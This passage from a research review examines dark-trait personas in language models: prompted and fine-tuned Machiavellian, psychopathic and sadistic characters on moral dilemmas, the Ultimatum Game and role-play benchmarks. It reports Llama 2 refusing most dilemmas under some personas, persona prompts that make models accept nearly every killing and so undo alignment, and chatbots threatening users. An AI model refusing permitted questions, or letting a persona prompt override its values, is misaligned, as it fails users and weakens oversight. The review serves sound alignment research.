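| ERNIE 3.5 | 100% | 74% | 45% |

People accepted about half of the sacrifices, so the high prompt moved ERNIE 3.5 towards the human rate and both GPT models further below it. In GPT-4, the low prompt seems to account for most of the 84-point gap between the two prompts. It raised acceptance by about 74 points, while the high prompt lowered it by about 10. An engineer who added an honesty prompt to GPT-4 would probably have seen a much smaller change than the published gap.

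The large effect of the low prompts is also a problem for the proposal. If one sentence can make a model accept nearly every killing, a user can undo the alignment with another sentence. Li and colleagues recognise this danger and call for ways to detect and block extreme persona prompts. They also accept that a prompt may change only how a model expresses itself, not its underlying dispositions. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that models and people share a "moral cognitive logic" based on Stability, since two of Stability's three component traits had opposite effects in the two groups.

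### Dividing money in the Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) used this game to test personas based on the dark factor, D, a general disposition that some psychologists think underlies all the dark traits.

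In their version the players divide €40. The proposer chooses between splitting the money equally and keeping €32, which leaves the responder €8. The responder always faces the unequal split. Ferraz and colleagues ran 17 open models, which anyone can download. The models have between 1 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers collected over 400,000 decisions and compared them with those of 4,166 people in Germany who had played the same game for a study by Benjamin Hilbig and Isabel Thielmann.

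The prompts describe five levels of D. At the lowest level, the character rarely harms others and puts fairness and cooperation above personal gain. At the middle level, it balances its own interests against other people's and sometimes gains at their expense. At the highest level, it pursues its interests ruthlessly and may enjoy others' suffering. The table shows the average for the 17 models.

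| Level of D in the prompt | Proposers who offered the equal split | Responders who accepted the unequal split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 (highest) | 17% | 75% |

(The figures for proposers at level 4 and responders at level 2 follow from other averages in the paper.)

As proposers, the models behaved fairly similarly to people. When Ferraz and colleagues sorted the human proposers into five levels by D score, fair offers fell from 90 percent at the lowest level to 34 percent at the highest. The models' drop was about a third larger, and all 17 models made fewer fair offers as D rose.

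As responders, the models showed no such trend. Their acceptance rate rose up to the middle level and then fell back to about where it started. Among people, acceptance depended strongly on D, so the models did not match them in this respect, even though the average rates were nearly equal. The models accepted 80 percent of the unequal offers and people accepted 81 percent.

Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves on the direction of that human effect. Their introduction says that people high in D accept more unfair offers, and they based a hypothesis on this, but their figures show the reverse, with the odds of acceptance about 60 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in D. If the figures are right, people high in D are more willing to give up €8 to hurt someone who treated them badly, and the models shifted slightly in the wrong direction, whereas if the introduction is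 right, the models shifted in the right direction but far too weakly. Either way, the persona changed what models offered much more than what they accepted.

Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the task. A responder compares €8 with nothing, which leaves little room for interpretation, while a proposer has to guess what the other player will tolerate. Psychologists have found that personality predicts people's behaviour less well when one option is obviously attractive. The explanation is plausible for the models, but it doesn't explain why human responders' choices varied so much with personality when they were offered the same €8.

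The wording of the prompts may partly explain this. It is clear what a ruthless proposer should do, but a ruthless responder could accept the €8 out of greed or reject it out of spite, and the prompt for the highest level mentions both motives. The lowest level is ambiguous too. A fair person might punish an unfair offer, while a person who avoids harming others might accept it, since a rejection costs the proposer €32. Different models could resolve these conflicts differently, which would make the average look flat.

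The models differed a great deal. Five of the 17 accepted every offer at every level of D. At the other extreme, Qwen 2.5's acceptance fell steeply as D rose (correlation −0.69). The model accounted for 42 percent of the variation in responders' decisions and the level of D for only 4 percent. For proposers, the model accounted for 23 percent and the level of D for 37 percent.

Ferraz and colleagues then gave five of the models more explicit prompts. These told a responder high in D that €8 is better than nothing and that punishment is pointless, and a responder low in D that greedy behaviour should not go unpunished. With the original prompts, the average correlation between D and acceptance for these five models had been −0.29, close to the human correlation of −0.31. With the explicit prompts, it rose to 0.46. The explicit prompts had replaced whatever the models had learned about dark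 people with the experimenters' own theory of them. The models followed that theory, but all five moved further from the human acceptance rates.

The models also had to justify each decision in a sentence or two. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 percent of these justifications at the lowest level of D and 9 percent at the highest, while mentions of gain became more common. This happened in both roles, so the persona greatly changed how responders described their motives but had little effect on their choices. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models reason in line with the persona but fail to act on it. That goes further than the evidence, because the prompt asked for the decision first and the justification afterwards, so the justifications can't establish what produced the choices.

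A small check with two proprietary models gave more extreme results. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always offered the equal split at the two lowest levels of D and never at the other three. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer. The evidence is thin, with only 200 decisions per model in each role, but these results don't suggest that more capable models play these characters more subtly.

### How much depends on the model

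GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0 responded to the same dark prompts in completely different ways, and the models that played the Ultimatum Game varied almost as much. Two studies of ordinary personas help show what kind of differences these are.

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models from six families, giving each the same 100 persona descriptions. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each persona.

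Costa and colleagues measure robustness, which is how consistent a model's ratings are when it plays the same persona repeatedly, and susceptibility, which is how much its ratings vary between personas. For robustness, they take the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each persona and question, average it over all personas and questions, and divide 1 by the result. For susceptibility, they take each persona's mean rating on a question, calculate the standard deviation of these means across personas, and average over the questions.

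The table shows one model from each family. The middle column is the average spread of repeated answers, in rating points. This spread equals 1 divided by the robustness.

| Model | Robustness | Spread of repeated answers | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
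| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Across the 15 models, robustness in this sense was unrelated to how much a change of persona moved a model's ratings (correlation −0.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was about 33 times as robust as the least robust models, but a change of persona moved its ratings about as much as theirs.

The factor of 33 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it comes from dividing by a very small number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always repeated its rating exactly, and Grok 4 typically varied by about a third of a point. In both models, the persona affected the ratings more than chance did.

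Model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). Susceptibility varied much less, with the highest value 1.6 times the lowest, and did not differ significantly between families. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and susceptibility from the initial training on text, which is similar for all the models. But models in one family usually share much of their initial training too, so comparing families can't separate the effects of the two stages. Cheung and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing versions of a single model.

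ERNIE 4.0 barely responded to dark prompts, which looks unusual given the small differences in susceptibility. Costa and colleagues did not test any ERNIE model, but ERNIE 3.5 clearly responded to Li and colleagues' prompts, so Baidu's models are not immune to personas in general. ERNIE 4.0's weak response could be due to a change between the two versions, the longer prompt used with it, or the traits themselves.

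In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) compared personas with the real groups they were meant to represent. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Its creators used millions of answers to estimate nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old, the many over the few, or humans over pets.

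Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 10,000 such scenarios, using 14 one-line personas in contrasting pairs, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive. They treated each persona's nine preferences as the coordinates of a point and measured the distance between the two points in each pair. They did the same for the human groups.

Conservative and progressive people hardly differed, with a distance of 0.12, but the distance between the two political personas was 0.48 in GPT-4o and 0.81 in GPT-3.5. In GPT-4o, much of this distance came from social status, because the conservative persona favoured people of higher status and the progressive one favoured people of lower status. Older and younger people differed more than any other pair (0.33), but GPT-4o's older and younger personas were nearly identical (0.06). These mismatches suggest that GPT-4o relied on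 stereotypes of how such people think.

Models also differ in how often they answer when given a persona. Without a persona, Llama 2 chose one of the two options in 93 percent of cases, but it did so in only 7 percent with a conservative persona and 6 percent with a very religious one. In the rest it refused or gave no clear choice. Its results for these personas therefore come from a small and probably unrepresentative set of scenarios. GPT-4o gave a valid answer at least 90 percent of the time with every persona.

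Personality prompts can also change how well a model performs in general. Using the Big Five prompts described earlier, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* found that setting conscientiousness low reduced scores on safety-related benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell. A model playing a careless character may get moral questions wrong for the same reason it gets history questions wrong, so a lower ETHICS score doesn't have to mean lower regard for morality.

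The same doubt applies to the low Conscientiousness prompt in the HEXACO experiment. Random answers would pull every acceptance rate towards 50 percent. GPT-4's rate moved that way, from 19 to 28 percent. But GPT-3.5's rate rose from 47 to 68 percent and ERNIE 3.5's from 67 to 83 percent, both ending further from 50, so carelessness alone can't explain the result in those two models.

### What the other tasks can say about norms

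The HEXACO results agree well with the earlier finding that dark prompts lower norm sensitivity. GPT-4's characters with low and high Honesty-Humility differed by 84 points. Its cruel and high-integrity characters differed by the same amount on trolley-like acts, and most of that gap came from differences in norm sensitivity.

But we can't tell from Li and colleagues' data where their gap came from, because every dilemma has the structure of a trolley problem. Readiness to act does seem to matter in this task. The Extraversion prompt describes a character who is talkative, cheerful and not inclined to deal with things passively. It contains nothing about harm or fairness, yet it raised acceptance by 30 points in GPT-3.5 and 15 in GPT-4. Readiness to act could also explain part of the Honesty-Humility effect.

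The Ultimatum Game avoids this problem for proposers, because neither split counts as doing nothing. A general preference for action therefore can't explain the fall in fair offers. Weaker regard for the norm of fairness could explain it, but a stronger desire for money would explain it equally well, since the unequal split pays the proposer €12 more if the responder accepts. Offering a choice between an equal split and one that favours the other player would help to separate these explanations, because a character who merely ignored fairness would sometimes give away more than half. A responder who rejects the offer enforces the norm but also loses money, so responders' choices provide little evidence about norm sensitivity in either direction.

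The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures which principles matter to a respondent and involves no action. It can show that a persona changes what a model endorses, but the results for Ultimatum Game responders are a reason not to assume that its choices change too. Scores on safety benchmarks depend on knowledge and care as well as moral judgement.

The Moral Machine can distinguish a reluctance to intervene from respect for a rule, because its nine preferences include one for letting the car stay on course and another for sparing people who are obeying the law. However, the rule concerns how the potential victims behave, not what the person deciding may do to them. Kim and colleagues used only demographic personas. Giving the same scenarios to a model playing a cruel character and a humane one would show whether a dark prompt changes either preference.

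## Why prompted characters come out exaggerated and alike

The dark characters in Wubuli's experiment were exaggerated and too similar to one another. Their norm sensitivity was close to zero, lower than is usual even in people with dark traits, and the Machiavellian, narcissist, psychopath and sadist all gave much the same answers. These two problems may have different causes, because a character can be exaggerated and still distinct.

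The model may be reproducing a stereotype from its training text, or its safety training may interfere with the role. The prompt may ask for a stronger trait than almost anyone has. Or one model, run many times, may give less varied answers than a sample of different people.

### Stereotypes from the training text

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbot behaviour as role play. If the prompt describes a narcissist, the most likely continuation is what narcissists say in the novels, scripts and articles in the training text. On this account, a chatbot that threatens its user is playing the rogue machine familiar from science fiction, not pursuing a secret agenda.

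Shanahan and colleagues add that a model doesn't settle on a single character. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may say it has thought of an object, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. A short persona prompt also leaves many characters possible, and each new conversation may produce a different one. Averaging over many runs would then leave only what these characters have in common.

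This is a description of models rather than an experiment, but research on simulated groups supports it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models to speak as members of 16 American groups, such as women, Generation Z or people with impaired vision. They put the same questions to 3,200 people, including both real members of each group and outsiders imitating them.

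One question was what life is like for the group. The models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models and six measures of similarity). The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

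Wang and colleagues explain the effect by noting that writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group may well come from outsiders. This should apply even more to dark traits, since few people call themselves sadists, while many novelists and journalists write about sadists. Researchers could test this by asking ordinary people to answer the dilemmas as a narcissist or a sadist would. If their answers were as extreme and as alike as the models' answers, the models would be reproducing a widely shared stereotype.

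In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates a subject's distinctive features and so makes the subject easier to recognise. They first train a program to tell answers given with a persona from answers given without one, then measure whether the persona's answers lean towards words typical of the persona or of the topic. When GPT-4 spoke about computers as a non-binary person, for example, it talked mostly about identity and activism. By this definition, Wubuli's dark characters are caricatures of a villain but not of a narcissist or a sadist, because nobody could tell from the answers which one was speaking.

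The sameness may come from the way models link traits to one another. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), models used people's Big Five scores to estimate how those people scored on other psychological scales. The estimated scores usually correlated in the same direction as people's actual scores, but more strongly. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites earlier work that also found much stronger correlations between personality traits in models than in people.

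Stronger correlations between traits would make characters both more alike and more extreme. Suppose that each pair of the four dark traits correlates at 0.5 in people, about the figure for cruelty and the other evil traits in Jiao and colleagues' sample. A narcissist who is two standard deviations above average in narcissism will then, on average, be one above in each of the other three traits. A sadist who is two above in sadism will, on average, be one above in narcissism, so the two differ by one standard deviation on both traits. If the correlation is 0.9 in a model, its narcissist will on average be 1.8 standard deviations above average in sadism, and the difference shrinks to 0.2. The narcissist's four scores will also add up to 7.4 instead of 5.

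Some of this amplification may be accurate, because a model's estimates could be free of the measurement error that weakens correlations between people's scores. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, the models that amplified the correlations most also predicted people's scores best. But measurement error is unlikely to explain why four traits collapsed into one.

Some models keep the human pattern. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave three models prompts that combined several traits and compared the correlations in their answers with those in people's answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's pattern of correlations matched the human one at 0.43, compared with 0.56 between two human samples. GPT-4o-mini got the direction of 69 percent of the associations right, close to the human figure of 72 percent, while a small Llama model did not reproduce the pattern. The prompts may partly explain the better results,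 since stating several traits leaves less for the model to fill in.

### Safety training and the Moral RolePlay benchmark

Training chatbots to be honest, helpful and harmless might make it hard for them to play anyone who is none of these things. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the Moral RolePlay benchmark to test this in *Too Good to be Bad*. They took scenes from fiction and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the characters, using 77 different personality traits in all and assigning each character one of four moral levels. Paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, are virtuous and altruistic. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, and villains, such as the young king Joffrey Baratheon, try to hurt people.

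The test uses 800 of these characters, 200 from each level. The prompt tells a model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and the scene, and asks it to carry on the story. Other language models then look for places where the performance contradicts the character, and deduct between 1 point for a minor lapse and 5 for a severe one. The score is:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the deductions, M is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of error in a longer performance. A character who speaks ten times and makes two errors, with deductions of 4 and 2 points, scores 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 3.1.

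| Moral level | Share of all characters in the collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Scores fell at every step, but most of the drop came between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Egoists are more common in the collection than paragons but scored half a point lower, so a shortage of examples to learn from probably doesn't explain the drop, even though villains are rare. The pattern was the same when the prompt said "you are" the character instead of "you are playing" the character. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help with villains (2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without).

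The gap between paragons and villains is smaller than the paper's title suggests. Each point deducted lowers the score by half a point, so a difference of 0.59 equals little more than one extra minor lapse per character. Four fewer speeches would lower a score by just as much, without any extra errors.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and point out that Claude models rank near the top for general conversation but only 10th to 16th of 18 as villains. GLM-4.6, the best villain with a score of 2.96, ranks 10th in general conversation. But a model may score low as a villain because it plays every role poorly. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 from paragons to villains and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.64, similar to the drops for Grok 4 Fast (0.72) and Qwen3-Max (0.71).

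The benchmark also includes no models without safety training. A much better test would compare versions of one model before and after chatbot training, as Cheung and colleagues did for omission bias. One of the four models Wang and colleagues tested was trained on data with moralising answers removed, and its answers were also less varied than people's. This suggests that the problem can occur without safety training, though safety training may make it worse, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially uniform.

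Safety training is an even less promising explanation of the exaggeration. If it simply restrained models, their dark characters should be milder than dark people. In Ferraz and colleagues' Ultimatum Game, 12 of the 17 models kept the larger share more than 99 percent of the time under the two darkest prompts. At the darkest level, 17 percent of all the models' offers were fair, and almost all of those came from the other five models, which must have offered the equal split more than half the time. People with the highest dark scores offered an equal split 34 percent of the time, so neither group of models behaved like them.

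### Full-strength traits and moderate people

A prompt that says "highly psychopathic" describes someone a researcher would rarely meet. Kratzke and colleagues give norms for the Short Dark Triad from 998 people, whose psychopathy scores have a mean of 2.16 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.62. A character who gives the most psychopathic answer to every question scores 5, which is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. If scores followed a normal curve, fewer than one person in 100,000 would score that high. The maximum scores for narcissism and Machiavellianism are 4.1 and 3.1 standard deviations above their means.

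If this explanation is right, the model may be answering a strange request correctly, and a milder prompt should give milder answers. Jiao and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for this. GPT-4's "evil" characters with low cruelty were about as sensitive to norms as Chinese students high in psychopathy, while the highly cruel ones were far less sensitive.

Ferraz and colleagues' five graded prompts are a more direct test. Milder prompts brought more fair offers, but from the mildest prompt to the strongest, fair offers fell more steeply than in people, and nearly half of the fall came between the second level and the middle one. Uneven wording doesn't seem to explain this uneven fall, since a program that measures similarity of meaning found nearly equal distances between the descriptions of neighbouring levels.

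GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 switched from always fair to never fair at that same step, although the middle description hardly describes a ruthless person. Full-strength wording therefore explains some of the exaggeration, but these two models played an extreme character even when the description was moderate.

Full-strength wording explains the sameness less well. It might have made all four of Wubuli's dark characters alike by pushing them down to zero, the lowest value possible in the CNI model, but the light characters were also alike, and they scored well above zero.

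### One model in place of many people

Wubuli's team compared repeated runs of two models with hundreds of different people. Wang and colleagues found that models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. They sorted answers into five categories, and 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of them.

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, does not fix the problem. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, it began to produce gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Ferraz and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 and found almost no difference in the choices.

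A lack of variety can turn a mild tendency into an extreme one. Suppose 60 percent of moderately selfish people keep the larger share of the money. A model that always gives the most common answer will keep it every time. People make selfish choices gradually more often as their dark scores rise, but this model would switch from never to always as soon as the human rate passed 50 percent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 behaved much like this.

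The same mechanism does not explain the answers to the moral dilemmas. The Chinese students high in psychopathy mostly refused forbidden acts that did more harm than good, mostly accepted both kinds of required acts, and split evenly on the trolley-like dilemmas. A model that gave the majority answer to each kind of dilemma, and also split evenly on the trolley-like ones, would have a norm sensitivity of 0.75 under the CAN formula, compared with the students' 0.16. Copying the majority of dark people would therefore make a character much more obedient to norms, which is the opposite of what happened.

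GPT-4 was not especially uniform in Jiao and colleagues' experiment either. Under the evil-trait prompts, its norm sensitivity had a standard deviation of about 0.39 after removing the 62 percent of variation that the trait settings explain, compared with 0.33 among people. Some of the remaining variation probably reflects particular combinations of traits, but there is no sign that repeated runs gave nearly identical answers.

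The stereotype explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the others because it covers both the exaggeration and the sameness, in both light and dark characters. Prompts that describe traits at full strength probably add to the exaggeration.

### Too good to play villains, or too extreme?

Yi and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that models are too good to play villains, while Wubuli's dark characters were too extreme. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmark deducts points for any departure from the character, so a villain can score low for being too nasty as well as for being too kind.

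In one scene, for example, Maeve, a cunning queen who relies on charm and deception, wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a secretive and suspicious king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of smiles and provocations and lost 8 points. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and gives away valuable information, and he shoves her and threatens to send her back "in pieces". That version lost 16 points, mostly because the characters were too open and too aggressive.

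Perhaps models lose subtle malice and keep the crude kind. This would explain both results, because the standard dilemmas allow only crude malice. A character can give the student the fatal drug or withhold it, but can't feign concern for her or do her a favour that it plans to exploit later.

Models' errors on the benchmark only partly support this idea. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.55 for hypocritical characters and 3.54 for deceitful ones, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. But manipulative characters, who should be among the hardest to play, had a penalty of only 3.39. Loyal villains had the highest of these penalties, 3.74. This result fits the stereotype explanation better, because safety training gives a model no reason to avoid loyalty, whereas a stock villain is usually a traitor. However, the result is based on only 23 characters, and models also did badly with loyal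 heroes (3.43).

The easiest and hardest villains to play don't divide neatly into crude and manipulative ones either. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive thug in *Trainspotting*, had a penalty of only 1.29, which fits the idea that crude malice is easy to play. But Rat, a cruel and violent character in *The Way of Shadows*, had one of the highest penalties, at 3.86. Old Whateley, a manipulative and malicious character from H. P. Lovecraft's tales, had a penalty of only 1.11.

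A better test would be a dilemma in which a Machiavellian has a selfish reason to follow the norm. Suppose the hospital director's promotion depends on a reputation for kindness, and reporters are following the student's case. A skilled Machiavellian would save the student. If the model plays the character as merely malicious, its Machiavellian would let the student die, and would again be indistinguishable from its sadist.

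### Using models in place of human participants

Researchers want to use models in place of people because models are cheap, fast and always available. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes a large replication project by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) puts the figure at 76 percent across 154 experiments.

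Such results support using a model as a cheap first check on the direction of an effect. Wubuli's team recommends this, and Kaufman agrees in his Beautiful Minds essay. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that models may supplement human participants in pilot studies or where the material would distress people, as dilemmas about killing children could.

Cheng and colleagues warn that published findings may be in a model's training text. A model could then reproduce them from memory, which would be weak evidence of how it would do on a new question. The link between dark traits and lower concern for moral rules is well known, so getting its direction right takes little skill.

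Models are much less suited to estimating the size of an effect. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 often produced larger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original studies had found none. The link between evil traits and action preference, which appeared in GPT-4 but not in people, may be an example.

A human study planned from a model's inflated effect can be too small to detect the real one. Cruelty correlated at −0.61 with norm sensitivity in GPT-4's runs and at −0.24 in people. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, a researcher relying on GPT-4's correlation would recruit about 19 people, but the human correlation calls for about 134. With only 19, the chance of detecting the real effect is about one in six, and the researcher might mistakenly conclude that GPT-4's correlation was in the wrong direction.

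Because models overestimate effects, some researchers propose using them only for comparisons, such as which of several interventions works best. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cautions that such rankings are coarser than they look, and that only comparison with human data can show by how much. It suggests using simulations to choose which published findings most need retesting with people.

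Prompted models can fail to rank even coarsely the effects of dark traits. Wubuli's models could not be used to tell whether narcissism or sadism lowers norm sensitivity more, because the two characters gave the same answers. Using models to study how traits combine is also risky. In the project by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced only 46 to 63 percent of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

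### Short prompts and present systems

In the same essay, Kaufman argues that a person brings a lifetime of experience to a dilemma, and that a model that has read everything about narcissism still can't do what a narcissist does. A reader commenting on the Beautiful Minds essay accepts the findings but rejects this conclusion. The reader points out that people don't become narcissists by reading about narcissism either, but through years of learning and social experience. A fair comparison, in the reader's view, would set a person against a system with lasting memory, goals and a history of its own, rather than against a short prompt. The reader adds that a 1903 aeroplane's inability to hover like a hummingbird didn't show that only animals could fly well.

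The reply is right about the logic, since a failure by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek can't show what every possible machine will do. It also fits Shanahan and colleagues' account, in which a long, consistent history would rule out more characters than a one-line description does. The subtitle of *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) claims that a model needs only a more detailed and realistic profile, but the paper concedes that simulated personalities are still far from real human traits.

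Longer prompts don't necessarily help. Wubuli's team explained to the models how the traits differ, and the characters still came out alike. When Ferraz and colleagues spelled out what each level of darkness meant for a responder, all five models moved further from human behaviour. Both additions described traits rather than a particular person. A biography that includes a job, a family and a few things the person would never do might work better. Researchers could test this by basing the biography on a real participant's life and comparing the model's answers with the participant's. They can also create a dark personality without describing a character, by fine-tuning a model or steering its internal activations.

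## Dark personas produced by fine-tuning and steering instead of prompts

Prompted dark characters tend to be extreme and hard to tell apart. Researchers can test whether the prompt or the model is responsible by using fine-tuning or steering to create dark characters without describing them. If these characters are milder and more distinct, the description in the prompt probably caused the problem. Otherwise, the cause is more likely what the model has learned about dark people.

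A prompt only adds text to what the model reads. Fine-tuning trains the model further on example answers, which changes its weights, so the new tendency remains even when no instruction mentions it. Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, and leaves the text and weights unchanged. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that goes with a trait, then strengthen or weaken that pattern as the model answers.

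### Training on questionnaire answers

In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied dark traits in people before training the traits into models. They recruited 318 English speakers online, who filled in the Short Dark Triad and an empathy questionnaire, answered moral dilemmas, and played games involving risk and lying. The researchers then used a form of regression that drops predictors if they add little to the others.

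People higher in Machiavellianism more often accepted harm that served a greater good. No dilemma score helped predict psychopathy, but low emotional empathy did. Other studies have linked psychopathy to low norm sensitivity, and this result doesn't contradict them, because the regression drops a dilemma score if empathy already provides the same information. For narcissism, the regression predicted new data slightly worse than guessing the average, so its evidence for a link between narcissism and selfish lies is weak.

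In the second half of the project, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, all since superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, two Gemini Flash models and Llama 3.3 70B. The training examples were statements from personality questionnaires, each paired with the answer that earns the highest score for the trait. A Machiavellian model, for example, learned to agree strongly that it is wise to flatter important people. The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements, and the sets for all three traits had about 140 in total. The researchers also trained light versions on the opposite answers.

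The experiment also included a general prompt, in which the models were told that they were simulating personality profiles for research and should show the traits from their training. The prompt named no trait, so it can't explain why the dark and light versions moved in opposite directions.

The table shows average scores on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training sets.

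| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three sets | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Every kind of dark training raised the scores for all three traits. The narcissistic models gained more in psychopathy (1.20 points) than in narcissism (1.04), and the Machiavellian models ended up more psychopathic than the models trained on psychopathic answers. Some spillover is realistic, since the traits also overlap in people. Badly worded descriptions can't explain it, because no prompt described a narcissist or a psychopath.

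### Harm without a greater good

Lulla and colleagues used ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the norm against it conflicts with the consequences. In a congruent dilemma, the same act would achieve too little to justify the harm, so the norm and the consequences both count against it. In a typical pair, the choice is whether to give people an experimental drug with lethal side effects. The drug would cure a deadly disease in the incongruent version and the flu in the congruent one.

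The table shows how often the models accepted the harm. The last column is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points.

| Training | Congruent | Incongruent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 27.3 |
| All three sets | 44.3% | 71.9% | 27.6 |
| Machiavellian answers | 54.0% | 71.2% | 17.2 |
| Psychopathic answers | 50.2% | 70.6% | 20.4 |
| Narcissistic answers | 40.3% | 67.5% | 27.2 |

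Greater concern for saving lives could explain the rise in the incongruent column, but not the rise in the congruent column, where the harm outweighs the good.

The last column shows how much the benefits influenced the answers. That influence stayed the same after training on all three sets together, but fell after training on the Machiavellian or psychopathic set alone. GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern under evil-trait prompts, which left its sensitivity to consequences unchanged but made it much less sensitive to norms.

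Random answers might explain part of the change. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that training on short, fixed replies made the models worse at following instructions. Random answers would pull both rates towards 50 percent, which could raise the congruent rate and shrink the difference between the two. But they could not raise the incongruent rate from about 50 percent to about 70.

A greater readiness to act is harder to rule out. In the CNI model's terms, both kinds of dilemma involve only acts that a norm forbids, so refusing always means doing nothing.

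The CNI equations show how much this matters. The congruent rate is R, or (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), and the difference between the two rates is C. Dividing R by 1 − C gives (1 − N)(1 − I), which is about 0.31 for the untrained models and 0.61 for the models trained on all three sets. Many combinations of N and I produce these values:

- If I was 0.30 throughout, N fell from 0.56 to 0.13.
- If N was 0.30 throughout, I fell from 0.56 to 0.13.

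A loss of regard for norms and a gain in readiness to act explain the data equally well. Dilemmas in which a norm requires a beneficial act would distinguish between these explanations. Acceptance of those acts should fall from 90 to 81 percent if regard for norms has declined, and rise from 71 to 94 percent if readiness to act has increased.

Of the three traits, narcissism had the mildest effect on the dilemmas when trained into the models, which fits its reputation as the mildest dark trait. In the lying game, though, the narcissistic models told the largest number of selfish lies, an average of 1.62 out of a possible three, compared with 1.53 for the psychopathic models, 1.43 for the Machiavellian models and 1.03 for the untrained models.

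These differences are small compared with the spread within each group, which is about 0.8 lies. In addition, the reported tests compare all the versions at once, including the untrained and light ones, so a significant result doesn't mean that the dark versions differ from each other.

Lulla and colleagues say that the trained models closely mirror people with dark personalities. The dilemma results support this only loosely. In people, Machiavellianism was linked to accepting harm for a greater good, but had almost no separate link to accepting pointless harm. In the Machiavellian models, acceptance rose more for pointless harm (32 points) than for harm that did some good (22 points).

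### Strengthening three features inside Llama

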